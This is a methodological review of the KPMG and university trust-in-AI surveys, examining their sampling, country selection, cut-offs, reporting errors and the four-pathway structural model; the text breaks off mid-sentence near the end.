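# The KPMG and university surveys of trust in AI: methods, trust model and reception

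## Who runs the surveys and how respondents are chosen

The KPMG and university surveys of trust in AI are four public opinion studies, published in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025. They cover how far people trust artificial intelligence, whether they accept its use, and how much they use it. Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management, and Steve Lockey, a research fellow, have worked on all four, first at the University of Queensland and then at the University of Melbourne. KPMG, an international accounting and consulting firm, has been their partner throughout and pays for part of the research. The best-known result of the 2025 report is that 46% of people are willing to trust AI systems, that is, to rely on a system's output or share information with it.

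For the first survey in the series, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis surveyed 2,575 Australians over four weeks in the first winter of the COVID-19 pandemic. The same three researchers then led a study that added the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. Its headline finding, as reported in the University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), was that 72% of people do not trust AI. For the third report, also titled *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues surveyed people in 17 countries just before the release of ChatGPT. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues expanded the survey to 47 countries in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

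| Report | Countries | Respondents | Fieldwork | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Australia | 2,575 | 24 June to 21 July 2020 | Queensland |
| 2021 | 5 | more than 6,000 | complete by June 2021 | Queensland |
| 2023 | 17 | more than 17,000 | late 2022 | Queensland |
| 2025 | 47 | 48,340 | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | Melbourne |

As of December 2026, the 2025 survey appears to be the latest wave, and it is still the one on Gillespie and colleagues' study page at Melbourne Business School.

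The share of people who distrust AI or hesitate to trust it fell from 72% in the 2021 survey to 61% in 2023 and 54% in 2025. Much of that fall probably comes from the choice of countries. People in emerging economies report a good deal more trust, and the surveys included none of these countries in 2021, four out of 17 in 2023, and 17 out of 47 in 2025 (the team uses the International Monetary Fund's division of countries into advanced and emerging). In the 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%. Those two figures come from separate samples, since the team recruits new people each time, and some of the questions changed between the waves.

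### Choosing the countries

Gillespie and colleagues chose the 47 countries to cover every region of the world, to include countries that lead in AI, and to reflect differences in how responsibly countries govern it.

To assess leadership in AI, the researchers relied mainly on the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks 193 countries by government strategy, technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The countries they chose rank at or near the top of their region. They also used private investment figures from Stanford University's AI Index to identify countries such as South Africa, Brazil and India, where activity was growing quickly from a low base. For the third criterion, they sought a range of scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores 138 countries on things like human rights protections and AI policy.

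This is a sensible way to find countries where a survey about AI will have something to measure, but the resulting set of countries does not represent the world. Twenty-five of the 47 countries are European and three are African. Singapore is the only one in Southeast Asia, and Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh are missing. The "emerging economies" in the 2025 report are 17 countries that the team selected partly because they are ahead of their neighbours in AI, so people there are probably more familiar with it than people in emerging economies generally.

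### Recruiting and filtering the respondents

In each country, the survey company Dynata supplied respondents from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for small rewards. For the 2020 survey, Lockey and colleagues say on their method pages only that they used "a research panel". The team then used quotas to match each sample to official statistics on the share of adults in each age group, gender and region. Once a sample had enough young men, for example, the team accepted no more. The team allowed the sample's shares to differ from the official ones by up to 5 percent. They call this a margin of error, but it describes the make-up of the sample, not the accuracy of the answers.

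Each country's sample had between 1,001 and 1,098 people. For the questions about trust, the team randomly assigned each respondent to one of four versions, asking about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI systems in general. A country's figure for trust in generative AI therefore comes from roughly 250 people.

Before the launch, the team ran two pilots, one with 751 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, and one with 793 in the United Kingdom and the United States. They gave respondents the definitions behind the new questions and asked whether the questions covered them. For the other languages they used back-translation, in which one professional translates the questionnaire out of English, another translates it back, and the two English versions are compared for changes in meaning. Back-translation is standard practice and worth doing.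 However, both pilots took place in rich English-speaking countries, and back-translation is better at catching a wrong word than a question that sounds natural in Arabic or Korean but that people there interpret differently.

Finally, the team removed careless respondents. It excluded people who finished implausibly fast and those who failed both attention checks, which were placed at different points in the questionnaire. It also excluded anyone who failed one check and either gave the same response all the way down a list, wrote nonsense in the open-ended questions, or gave contradictory answers. The method appendix does not include a count of these removals, which would have helped in judging the original quality of the panels.

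These checks are aimed at inattentive people, and Gillespie and colleagues describe no check designed to detect answers written by a language model. A model reads every question, varies its ratings and writes sensible open-ended text, and a script can wait long enough to look human. This may not have mattered much in late 2024, when a respondent would mostly have had to paste questions into a chatbot by hand. Any new wave would face AI agents that can fill in a web form by themselves.

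### Why quotas do not make a random sample

Gillespie and colleagues describe their samples as "nationally representative", and most of them are representative by age, gender and region. Readers could easily take the phrase to mean more than that.

In a random sample, every adult has a known chance of selection, so researchers can calculate a margin of error. For a sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 people and a share near one half. The formula covers only the chance error from random selection, and a volunteer panel isn't randomly selected. Most adults never joined the panel, so their chance of selection is zero, and nobody knows how their answers would have differed.

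The error that matters here comes from the adults a panel can't reach. If a panel can reach a fraction *c* of a country's adults, and those adults differ by *d* points from the rest, the survey is off by (1 − *c*) × *d*. For example, if the panel reaches half of the adults, and 60% of them trust AI against 40% of the rest, the survey result will be 60% when the true figure is 50%. The formula doesn't include sample size, so surveying 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would make the estimate more precise but still leave it 10 points too high.

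Quotas help when they remove the difference *d*, that is, when people of the same age, gender and region think alike whether or not they join panels. That may be roughly true for some subjects, but there is a specific reason to doubt it for trust in AI. People who join online panels are already comfortable giving personal information to a company online, and willingness to share information with an AI system is one of the two main things the team counts as trust. Joining a panel and trusting AI therefore probably go together, even among people of the same age, gender and region.

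In the first survey, Lockey and colleagues asked whether respondents had downloaded COVIDSafe, the Australian government's contact-tracing app, and 43% had. An Australian National University survey of 3,249 people about a month earlier had found 44%. Downloading a government tracking app is a reasonable proxy for trusting technology with one's data, so the match is some evidence that the sample was representative. But it is one question in one rich country where nearly everyone is online, and the 2025 survey extends the same method to Nigeria, Egypt and India.

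The team's statistical precautions do not address this problem either. The team reports a difference between groups only if it is statistically significant at p < .001 and exceeds a minimum size, which screens out trivial differences that could reach significance in such a large dataset. But a difference caused by who joins panels can be large enough to pass both tests easily.

### Where the samples depart from the population

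Gillespie and colleagues report that they could not find enough people over 65 in eight countries. The gap was largest in Slovenia, where the expected share based on official statistics was 27% but the sample had 11%. The others were Greece (27% expected, 16% achieved), Portugal (27% and 17%), Lithuania (25% and 14%), Israel (18% and 11%), China (17% and 10%), Türkiye (13% and 7%) and Egypt (9% and 5%). Younger people report more trust, so these gaps probably raise the trust figures. But five of the eight countries are advanced economies, so the shortage of older respondents is not an obvious explanation for higher trust in the emerging economies.

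Costa Rica arguably belongs as a ninth country on the team's list of those where older people were hard to reach. In the table of sample demographics, only 1% of its respondents are over 65, while 62% are between 25 and 44. The same table shows 10% over 65 for Mexico, though Mexico's population is if anything younger than Costa Rica's. The team does mention that Costa Rica's sample has one of the lowest average ages, 35.

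The United Arab Emirates sample is 68% men. This is mostly accurate, because so many migrant workers are men that men far outnumber women among adults in the country. The education figure is odd, however, since 82% of the sample have a university degree. Much of the country's male surplus consists of labourers on building sites and in similar jobs, and very few of them can be in a sample with so many graduates. The survey therefore filled its quota for men largely with men from outside this group.

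Education is generally the more serious gap, because the surveys set no quota for it. The team acknowledges that samples in emerging economies tend to contain too many graduates, and that online respondents there are usually younger, richer and more urban than the population. The six countries that the team singles out for especially high trust show how large this skew can be.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | University-educated | Over 65 |
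|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 78% | 6% |
| India | 76% | 87% | 8% |
| Egypt | 71% | 82% | 5% |
| China | 68% | 76% | 10% |
| United Arab Emirates | 65% | 82% | 1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 62% | 74% | 1% |
| All 47 countries | 46% | 51% | 18% |

These six samples also have the highest shares of graduates in the survey. Graduates report more trust than other people, so the makeup of the samples must explain some of the unusually high trust in these countries. It can't explain all of it, because South Korea has the seventh-highest share of graduates, at 73%, and fewer than half of the respondents there trust AI.

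Some of the country samples have smaller limitations. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than their countries' populations. The team found no reliable data on where people live in the United Arab Emirates and Slovenia, so nobody can check whether those samples match the population by region. The Chinese sample covers only the mainland.

### Does the gap between emerging and advanced economies survive?

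In the 2025 report, 57% of respondents in emerging economies are willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. This comparison may be misleading if the Indian respondents are mostly graduates while the German respondents resemble the general population.

Gillespie and colleagues anticipated this worry and reran the comparison with a multivariate analysis of covariance, which estimates how far groups would differ if they had the same mix of ages and education levels. "The pattern of results did not change," they write, and the differences remained significant and large enough to matter. This answers the simplest version of the worry, because people in the emerging economies still report more trust in AI than people of similar age and schooling in the other group of countries.

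The method can't make up for people who are missing from the sample. Only about 130 of the Indian respondents lack a degree, and they too have joined an online panel, so they are an unusual group to represent the hundreds of millions of Indians without one. Degree holders are also a smaller and more privileged group in India or Egypt than in Canada, so people with the same education are less comparable across countries. The team did not control for income or city living. Income would be hard to use anyway, because respondents placed themselves on a ten-step scale from the lowest income group to the highest, and the middle of that scale means a different income in Nigeria than in Norway. The team also could not control for willingness to join a panel, since everyone in the data was willing.

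The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how low trust outside the panels would have to be to eliminate the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies. If the panels can reach half of the adults in emerging economies, trust among the other half would have to be 36 points lower than among respondents. That would put it at 21%, which seems unlikely because the lowest figure for any country in the survey is Finland's 25%. If the panels can reach only three adults in ten, trust among the rest would have to be about 31%, which is close to the level in several European countries. The calculation also assumes that the panels in advanced economies are accurate, which favours the sceptic. The direction of the gap is probably right, but its size and the 57% figure for emerging economies could easily be wrong by ten points or more.

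Gillespie and colleagues also cite a survey by Google and the polling company Ipsos that found more AI use and more positive attitudes in emerging economies. The agreement between the two surveys is strong evidence only if the Google and Ipsos survey reached people whom online panels miss.

### What the global average averages

The report does not spell out how the worldwide 46% is put together, but one can work it out. There are 30 advanced economies in the survey (one sentence in the report has 29, but the list of countries comes to 30) and 17 emerging ones. If every country counts the same, the average is

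(30 × 39 + 17 × 57) / 47 = 45.5,

which agrees with the published 46% once one allows for rounding in the inputs. Averaging the 47 separate country figures gives 45.8. The same sum works for acceptance of AI (65% and 84% give 72%) and for regular use (58% and 80% give 66%), and both match the published totals. Since every country has about 1,000 respondents, simply pooling everyone produces this result without any deliberate weighting.

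Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, is weighted the same as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The resulting averages describe a typical country in the survey well but describe people poorly, and the report's summary uses them to describe people: "over half (54%) are wary about trusting AI."

Weighting by population would reverse that headline, with a majority trusting AI. More than half of the inhabitants of the 47 countries live in China or India, and 68% of respondents in China and 76% in India trust AI. Even if those two countries got only half of the total weight and everyone else were at the advanced economies' 39%, the average would be above 55%. But that figure would depend heavily on the Chinese and Indian samples, in which 76% of Chinese and 87% of Indian respondents have degrees, so it would not be a reliable estimate of world opinion either. The country figures, with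 their known gaps, are safer to use than any single global percentage.

### A check against other Australian surveys

The series started in Australia, where other surveys offer a comparison. In the 2025 report, 50% of Australians use AI "regularly", which includes people who use it only every few months. The Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), which announces a study made in partnership with Google, gives the main figure in its title.

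The university's figure is similar to the 2025 report's, but it should be clearly higher if both samples mirrored the population. It counts anyone who has *ever* used generative AI, which is a looser measure, and it came out about a year and a half after the 2025 report's fieldwork, during which AI use was spreading. The similarity fits the suspicion that online panels contain too many AI users. It could also have arisen without such a bias, because Gillespie and colleagues asked about AI tools of every kind, not only generative ones.

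*AI usage shows an even gender split*, from the market research company Roy Morgan, gives a third estimate, of 6.8 million men and 6.7 million women using AI in Australia. If all of them were adults, that would be around 60% of the adult population, well above the university's "almost half". These estimates are too far apart to show that the KPMG survey's 50% is too high, and differences in what counts as using AI may matter as much as differences in who answered.

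## How trust, trustworthiness and acceptance are measured

Any figure for trust in AI depends on how trust is defined. Gillespie and colleagues define it as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system", based on positive expectations of how the system will work. People make themselves vulnerable when they act on a chatbot's medical advice, which could be wrong, or give it their medical history, which could leak.

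The definition comes from research on trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, even without being able to monitor or control that party. *Not So Different After All* (Rousseau and colleagues, 1998) compared definitions from several disciplines and reached a similar one, the intention to accept vulnerability because one expects good things of the other party.

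Mayer and his co-authors also separated trust from trustworthiness, which they defined as the ability, goodwill and integrity that give people a reason to trust someone. A patient can believe that a surgeon is excellent and still refuse the operation, because only the operation involves a risk. In the 2025 survey, 58% of people see AI systems as trustworthy but only 46% are willing to trust them. Gillespie and colleagues also explain this gap by risk, which people take on when they trust a system but not when they merely judge it trustworthy.

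Because goodwill and integrity are awkward to ask about in a machine, the team instead asks whether AI systems are safe and ethical to use, which includes security, fairness and privacy. Much of that depends on the company running the system, so a low score may partly reflect distrust of companies.

### The questions

| Concept | Sample wording | Answer scale |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: reliance | "rely on information or content provided by an AI system" | 7 points, completely unwilling to completely willing |
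| Trust: information sharing | "share relevant information about yourself" | same |
| Trust: direct | "trust AI systems" | same |
| Trustworthiness: ability | "produce output that is accurate" | 7 points, strongly disagree to strongly agree |
| Trustworthiness: safe and ethical use | "are safe and secure to use" | same |
| Acceptance | "To what extent do you accept/approve the use of AI" | 5 points, not at all to completely |

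The trust scale has seven questions, each beginning "How willing are you to". The team adapted it from Gillespie's 2012 publication on measuring trust in organizations. The nine statements about trustworthiness begin "I believe most AI applications", and the team adapted them from a scale for trust in online sellers that McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar published in 2002.

The survey divides trustworthiness into two parts, and people have more faith in the ability of AI systems (65%) than in their safety and ethics (52%). The difference appears at both ends of the range of countries. In Finland, half of respondents think AI systems provide a helpful service and a third think they are safe and secure. In Egypt, the figures are 83% and 72%.

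### Four kinds of AI

Before answering, each respondent read a short description of a randomly assigned subject, either AI in general or one of three applications. Healthcare AI was described as helping doctors diagnose patients and choose treatments, human resources AI as helping managers decide whom to hire and promote, and generative AI as creating text, images and other content from prompts.

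| Kind of AI | Willing to trust | Ambivalent | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| AI in general | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Generative | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Human resources | 42% | 19% | 39% |

Because respondents were assigned at random and about 12,000 answered each version, the ten-point difference between healthcare and human resources can't come from differences between the respondents. Healthcare was also the most trusted application in 42 of the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this is because people see a direct benefit in better diagnosis and trust the medical profession.

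The descriptions may also have contributed. Respondents read that healthcare AI is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which assumes that it works, whereas the description of human resources AI mentions predicting "who is most likely to quit". Few respondents could compare these descriptions with their own experience. Only 18% of those asked about healthcare AI, the most trusted application, said they had experience with it, compared with 21% for human resources AI and 50% for generative AI.

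The level of trust depends on its form, even within healthcare, where 57% of respondents would share information with an AI system but only 48% would rely on its output. The team found a difference between sharing and relying in the other applications too.

The overall figure of 46% is an average of the four versions, so it depends slightly on which applications the team chose. Without healthcare it would be 44%.

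### How cut-offs make the headlines

The team measures trust on a 7-point scale and counts every answer from "somewhat willing" upwards as trust, which produces the finding that "46% are willing to trust AI". It calls the 19% who answer "neither willing nor unwilling" ambivalent, and the remaining 35% are on the unwilling side. The 54% reported as "wary" are the ambivalent and unwilling groups combined.

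Thirty-three percent of people highly or completely accept AI, 39% moderately accept it, and 28% accept it slightly or not at all. The headline that 72% accept AI includes the moderate group, whereas the headline about trust counts the middle answer against AI.

| | Middle answer counted in favour | Middle answer counted against |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 65% are willing or ambivalent | **46% are willing, 54% are wary** |
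| Acceptance | **72% accept AI at least moderately** | 33% accept AI highly or completely |

The headlines that the team chose are in bold. The averages of the 47 country scores are just above the middle of the scale for both trust (4.1, where 4 is neutral) and acceptance (3.1, where 3 is "moderately"), although the headlines sound as though people accept AI far more than they trust it.

Treating the scales differently makes sense because the trust scale runs from unwilling to willing, so "neither" expresses no willingness, while the acceptance scale starts at zero, so "moderately" expresses some acceptance. But "slightly" also expresses some acceptance, so by this reasoning 72% is too low for what Gillespie and colleagues call "at least some level of acceptance". They also write that moderate acceptance indicates "a level of ambivalence", and on the trust scale ambivalence puts a person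 among the wary. The three-way splits are more informative than either headline figure.

"Wary" is a fair word for a group that includes the undecided. But the University of Melbourne's announcement of the results, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, wrongly describes more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI", when only 35% are unwilling.

The overall percentages also seem to be averages of the percentages for individual questions. For the eight questions about assurance mechanisms (measures such as monitoring and independent audit), the average is 82.6%, and the published total is 83%. The averages for twelve expected benefits (82.8%) and thirteen risks (78.7%) also match the published 83% and 79%. If the team calculated trust in the same way, 46% is the average share of people who were willing on each question. Someone who would rely on AI but not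 give it personal data would then count partly as trusting and partly as wary, and the share of people unwilling on every question would be smaller than 35%, perhaps much smaller.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The best evidence about change comes from the 17 countries that the team surveyed in both years, although the separate samples can't show which individuals had changed their views. Where the team had changed a scale, it recalculated the scores from the questions that were the same or similar in both surveys. It left generative AI, which it had not asked about in 2022, out of the comparison.

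| | 2022 | 2024 | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% | down in 12 of 17 |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% | down in 13 of 17 |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% | up in 15 of 17 |

All three measures moved in the same direction in most countries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The shifts look smaller as averages. Average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on the 7-point scale, but the percentage of people classed as willing fell by nine points because many were close to the cut-off. For these comparisons, the team dropped its minimum-size rule and required only statistical significance, arguing that small changes can reveal a consistent trend. That is reasonable for the overall pattern, but less so for a small change in a single country.

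Japan had the largest fall in reliance, from 43% to 21%, but its average score for trustworthiness fell only from 4.5 to 4.4. Either Japanese respondents became much less willing to depend on systems that they rated about the same, or something in the sample or the questions changed. The first explanation would illustrate why the team measures reliance and trustworthiness separately.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people used AI more, learned its limitations and became more careful about relying on it. This is plausible, but people may also have understood the question differently. In late 2022, just before ChatGPT, they might have taken "AI systems" to mean a voice assistant or film recommendations. Two years later, many would have thought of chatbots that write fluent text and sometimes invent facts. Leaving out the generative AI version doesn't solve this problem, because respondents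 asked about AI in general could still think of chatbots. The healthcare version should be less affected, so a similar fall there would be better evidence that attitudes had changed.

### Why the headlines point the other way

The share of respondents who were wary fell from the 72% that the University of Queensland reported in 2021 to 61% and then 54%, which suggests that trust is growing. But over the same two years as the last drop, reliance on AI fell by nine points in the 17 countries.

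The share of people wary of trusting AI fell from 72% in the 2021 survey to 54% in the 2025 survey, and about half of that fall is explained by the addition of countries where people trust AI more. In the five countries of the 2021 survey, an average of 37% were willing to trust AI in the 2025 survey, so 63% were not. The new countries explain little of the fall from 61% in the 2023 report to 54%, because the wary share in the 2025 survey is still about 55% in the 17 countries that the 2023 report covered.

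Most of that step probably comes from the measure itself. On the headline measure, the share willing to trust AI rose by about six points, from 39% in late 2022 (everyone except the 61% who were wary) to about 45% in the 17 countries in 2024. On the matched measure in Gillespie and colleagues' later comparison, the share willing to *rely* on AI fell by about nine points over the same period, from 52% to about 43%.

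Both results come from the same survey, so the 13-point gap between them must come from the choice of questions, the kinds of AI included, or the way the team turned answers into percentages, not from a change in public opinion. The fall from 52% to 43% is the better guide to how opinion changed, because the team matched the questions and the kinds of AI before calculating it.

### Errors in the reported changes

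Some of the changes over time described in the 2025 report do not match the country scores in its appendix. Gillespie and colleagues write that self-reported knowledge of AI increased in Estonia, Brazil, China and South Africa, but in the appendix China's score falls from 3.5 to 3.1 on a 5-point scale. The Netherlands is not on their list, though its score rises from 2.0 to 2.4, a larger increase than South Africa's, so the team may have written China instead of the Netherlands.

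The team also writes that the importance of assurance mechanisms for trust increased significantly in all 17 countries, but Brazil's score falls from 5.9 to 5.6. The published 2022 average of 5.0 also looks wrong, because the 17 country scores average 5.3 and only Japan's is below 5.0. The 2024 scores do average the published 5.6, so the increase is about 0.3 points, half of what the published averages imply.

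A smaller inconsistency affects the 2022 average for worry, which is 2.4 in the main text but 2.6 in the appendix. The country scores are consistent with the appendix figure. Worry still rose in nearly every country. None of these errors changes the direction of an overall result, but the appendix is the better source for changes in a single country.

### Do the scales measure trust?

The team tested whether the questions in each scale go together, using Cronbach's alpha. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r* between them, the standardized version is

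α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The survey's scales have Cronbach's alphas of 0.81 to 0.96, which is good. For comparison, seven questions with an average correlation of 0.6 give an alpha of 0.91. But a high alpha shows only that people answer the questions consistently. Seven questions about general enthusiasm for technology could score just as well without measuring trust.

Respondents may not separate trust from trustworthiness as neatly as the theory does. The correlation between the two measures is 0.79. Random error in the answers makes a correlation look weaker than it is, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two alphas corrects for this. If both alphas are 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.88. People who think AI is trustworthy also tend to be willing to trust it, and the team combines the two measures in its statistical model.

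A tougher test is whether scores respond to the quality of an actual system. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), Scharowski and colleagues tested two other questionnaires this way by showing people trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. One questionnaire performed well and the other needed improvement. They also found that trust and distrust can coexist, which a single scale from unwilling to willing cannot record. The KPMG survey asks about broad categories of AI, so it cannot include this kind of test.

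Stated trust also looks like an imperfect guide to what people do. Two-thirds of respondents use AI at least every few months, and 54% are not willing to trust it, so at least a fifth must use AI without saying they trust it. People can use AI without trusting it if they check the output, but two in three employees report having relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. The survey may therefore understate how much people depend on AI in practice.

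### Do people in different countries use the scales alike?

Comparisons between countries assume that "somewhat willing" means about the same everywhere. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995), Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of a scale more often than students in the United States and Canada. The effect was small and made little difference to comparisons of averages, but percentages based on a cut-off next to the middle are more easily distorted. A habit of choosing the middle answer would make a country look warier about trusting AI and also more accepting of it.

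Another habit is agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes. This cannot be the main reason for high trust in emerging economies, because people there do not agree more with negative statements about AI. Concern about risks is almost identical in emerging (78%) and advanced economies (79%). Agreement that AI needs regulation is lowest in India (48%), which has the second-highest trust, and highest in Finland (86%), which has the lowest trust.

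Subtler differences could remain between countries in how the questions relate to the underlying concept. Researchers usually check for these with a test of measurement invariance. The method appendix covers reliability and whether each scale measures a single thing, but it does not mention this test. Such differences might affect the ranking of countries a few points apart, but they are unlikely to account for large gaps, such as the one between Nigeria and Finland.

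### Is more trust better?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her talk *What We Don't Understand About Trust* (2013) that the aim should be more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. Lee and See similarly argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that people misuse a machine when they trust it beyond its abilities and miss its benefits when they trust it too little.

By this standard, nobody can tell from the survey whether 46% is too low or too high. That would require comparing people's trust in a particular system with how well it works, and the questions cover only trust. The fall since 2022 is hard to interpret for the same reason. AI systems became more capable over those two years, while fewer people saw them as trustworthy. People may have expected too much before, or they may now be underestimating the technology, and the figures would be the same in either case.

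Gillespie and colleagues accept much of this. They warn against treating lower trust in advanced economies as a deficit, saying it may be "appropriate rational caution" given the state of AI and its regulation. They also warn that high trust can lead to complacency. Yet their summary presents the 54% who are wary as evidence that trust "remains a significant challenge", which makes sense only if at least some of those people ought to trust AI more. The 54% includes both doctors who won't rely on an unreliable diagnostic tool and doctors who refuse to use an excellent one.

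## The four-pathway model of trust

The team has tried from the start to explain trust in AI as well as measure it. It now uses a statistical model with four groups of predictors, which it calls pathways. In the 2025 version, the institutional pathway is by far the strongest predictor. People trust AI more if they believe that current laws make it safe and that companies, governments and other bodies will use it well. Expected benefits come second, while knowledge of AI and concern about its risks are much weaker predictors. The model can't show that better regulation would raise trust.

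### Where the model comes from

In 2021, Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 102 articles by the problem they addressed. The five problems were that AI systems are hard to explain, can be inaccurate, take over human tasks, may seem human and need a lot of personal data. The team also found two general ways of building trust, familiarity with AI and good governance. Empirical studies supported familiarity, but the case for governance was mostly theoretical. The main evidence for governance was a national survey, presumably the team's own from 2020, in which beliefs about whether regulation was adequate predicted trust best.

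For the 2020 report, the team tested four predictors of trust: whether people thought current laws were adequate, how they expected AI to affect jobs, how familiar they were with AI, and how uncertain they thought its effect on society was. The 2021 report covered similar topics in five countries. In 2023, the team grouped a wider set of predictors into the four pathways, and in 2025 it added better measures of AI literacy.

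The adequacy of laws was the strongest predictor of trust in 2020, and the institutional pathway was the strongest in 2023 and 2025. The sizes of the coefficients are harder to compare, because a coefficient depends on the other predictors in the model, and the team changed both the predictors and the countries between surveys.

### The four pathways

The institutional pathway combines confidence in the organizations that develop and use AI with the belief that current laws and rules are enough to make AI use safe. Respondents rated their confidence in their government, big technology companies, commercial organizations, universities and healthcare institutions. The theory comes partly from research on online shopping, where people who can't judge a seller may still buy because they trust the legal and technical protections around the sale.

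The motivational pathway covers the benefits people expect from AI. It follows a long line of research showing that people adopt a technology mainly because they find it useful.

The knowledge pathway includes people's ratings of how well they understand and can use AI, and whether they have had any training in it. It also includes a short test of whether they know that social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. Most of these measures are self-assessments, so the pathway partly measures confidence.

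The uncertainty pathway measures people's concern about a list of risks. It is based on the theory that people find it harder to trust a technology when its effects are uncertain. The pathway's coefficient is small, which Gillespie and colleagues think helps explain why people use AI despite their worries.

### How the model works

Structural equation modelling combines two steps. It first infers each concept from several survey questions. Nobody can observe trust directly, so the method treats the answers about trust as imperfect signs of one underlying score and uses only what they have in common. It then estimates how well the underlying scores predict one another. For trust, the 2025 result is

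trust = .62 × institutional + .23 × benefits + .11 × knowledge − .08 × risks + an unexplained part.

All scores are in standard deviations. The model predicts that if two people expect the same benefits and have the same knowledge and level of worry, but one is one standard deviation more positive about laws and institutions, that person's trust will be .62 standard deviations higher.

A second equation predicts acceptance from trust and the same four pathways. Each pathway can therefore be related to acceptance both directly and through trust. The coefficient for trust in this equation is .43, so the indirect part equals the pathway's coefficient on trust multiplied by .43.

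| Pathway | On trust | On acceptance, directly | On acceptance, through trust | On acceptance, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | .62 | .17 | .27 | .44 |
| Motivational | .23 | .22 | .10 | .32 |
| Knowledge | .11 | .12 | .05 | .17 |
| Uncertainty | −.08 | −.05 | −.03 | −.08 |

Gillespie and colleagues describe trust as "a central mechanism" linking the other factors to acceptance. That fits the institutional pathway, where about 60% of the total effect on acceptance runs through trust, but it fits the benefits and knowledge pathways less well, because about 70% of their effects bypass trust. Seeing AI as useful may lead people to approve of it without making them much more willing to rely on it.

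The acceptance equation also includes university education and living in an emerging economy, with coefficients of .01 and .03. Acceptance is 19 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, but this gap nearly disappears once the model accounts for trust and the four pathways. The gap is due to differences in these attitudes, or at least goes along with them.

### What good fit means

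The model explains 79% of the variance in trust and 72% of the variance in acceptance, which is a lot for a survey. It also fits the data reasonably well, meaning that the correlations it predicts between pairs of questions are reasonably close to the actual correlations.

The team reports a chi-square of 113,120, a measure of total misfit, with 2,272 degrees of freedom and 46,524 respondents. (That is about 1,800 fewer people than in the full sample, probably because of missing answers.) The degrees of freedom imply that the model contains around 70 questions. With so many respondents, even tiny errors make a chi-square test fail, so researchers use other measures. One is the root mean square error of approximation:

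RMSEA = √((χ² − *df*) / (*df* × (*N* − 1))) = .03.

Hu and Bentler's *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes* (1999) recommends a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) below about .06. The trust model's typical gap between predicted and actual correlations (SRMR) is .07, within their limit of about .08. Its comparative fit index (CFI) is .94, slightly short of their .95, which means the model removes 94% of the misfit that would result from assuming all the questions are unrelated.

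These figures mostly test whether the questions group into the proposed concepts, and provide almost no evidence about which concept influences which. The model links trust to acceptance and links every pathway to both. If it also lets the pathways correlate with each other, as such models usually do, it can reproduce any pattern of correlations among the six concepts. Apart from the two demographic variables, a model with the arrows reversed would fit exactly as well. In that model, accepting AI leads people to trust it, and trusting it gives them confidence in the institutions behind it.

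### Causes or correlations?

In their statistical notes, Gillespie and colleagues write that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred", because people answered all the questions at one time and about themselves. Yet in the main text they call the predictors "drivers" and write that AI literacy "influences" trust. They also base practical advice on the coefficients, such as offering people more opportunities to learn about AI. iTnews also used causal language in *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*, an article about the 2023 report, where it described Australians' low trust as "driven largely by" a perceived lack of safeguards.

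The influence could easily run the other way. Someone who has used a chatbot happily for a year may assume that the rules are adequate without knowing what they are. Most respondents (83%) are not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so their answers about whether the laws are sufficient are probably closer to a general feeling about AI and government than to an assessment of regulation.

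The EU's AI Act was already in force during the survey, but people in the countries it covers did not rate regulation as more adequate than people in other advanced economies did. Gillespie and colleagues reasonably point out that the Act's first obligations took effect only in February 2025, just after the fieldwork. Still, passing the law had not visibly changed how adequate people thought regulation was, which is the belief that best predicts trust.

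Income may also account for part of the link. Among people with high incomes, 69% think current regulation is sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes. High earners are also about twice as likely to trust AI and much more likely to have had AI training (70% against 18%). If being well off makes people more comfortable with both institutions and new technology, the two attitudes will correlate even if neither affects the other. The published model includes education but not income.

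### Is the strongest predictor really separate from trust?

The institutional questions are about whether laws make AI safe and whether organizations will use it in the public interest. The model's trust score combines willingness to trust AI with its perceived trustworthiness, including whether it is safe and ethical to use. These topics overlap, so a person could hardly answer one set of questions without thinking about the other.

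The published figures allow a rough estimate of the overlap. If the four pathways were unrelated to each other, they would explain .62² + .23² + .11² + .08² = .46, or 46% of the variance in trust. The actual figure is 79%. The other 33 points arise because the pathways overlap, for example because people who have confidence in institutions also expect more benefits. If *X* is the part of this .33 that comes from overlap among the other three pathways, the correlation between the institutional pathway and trust is

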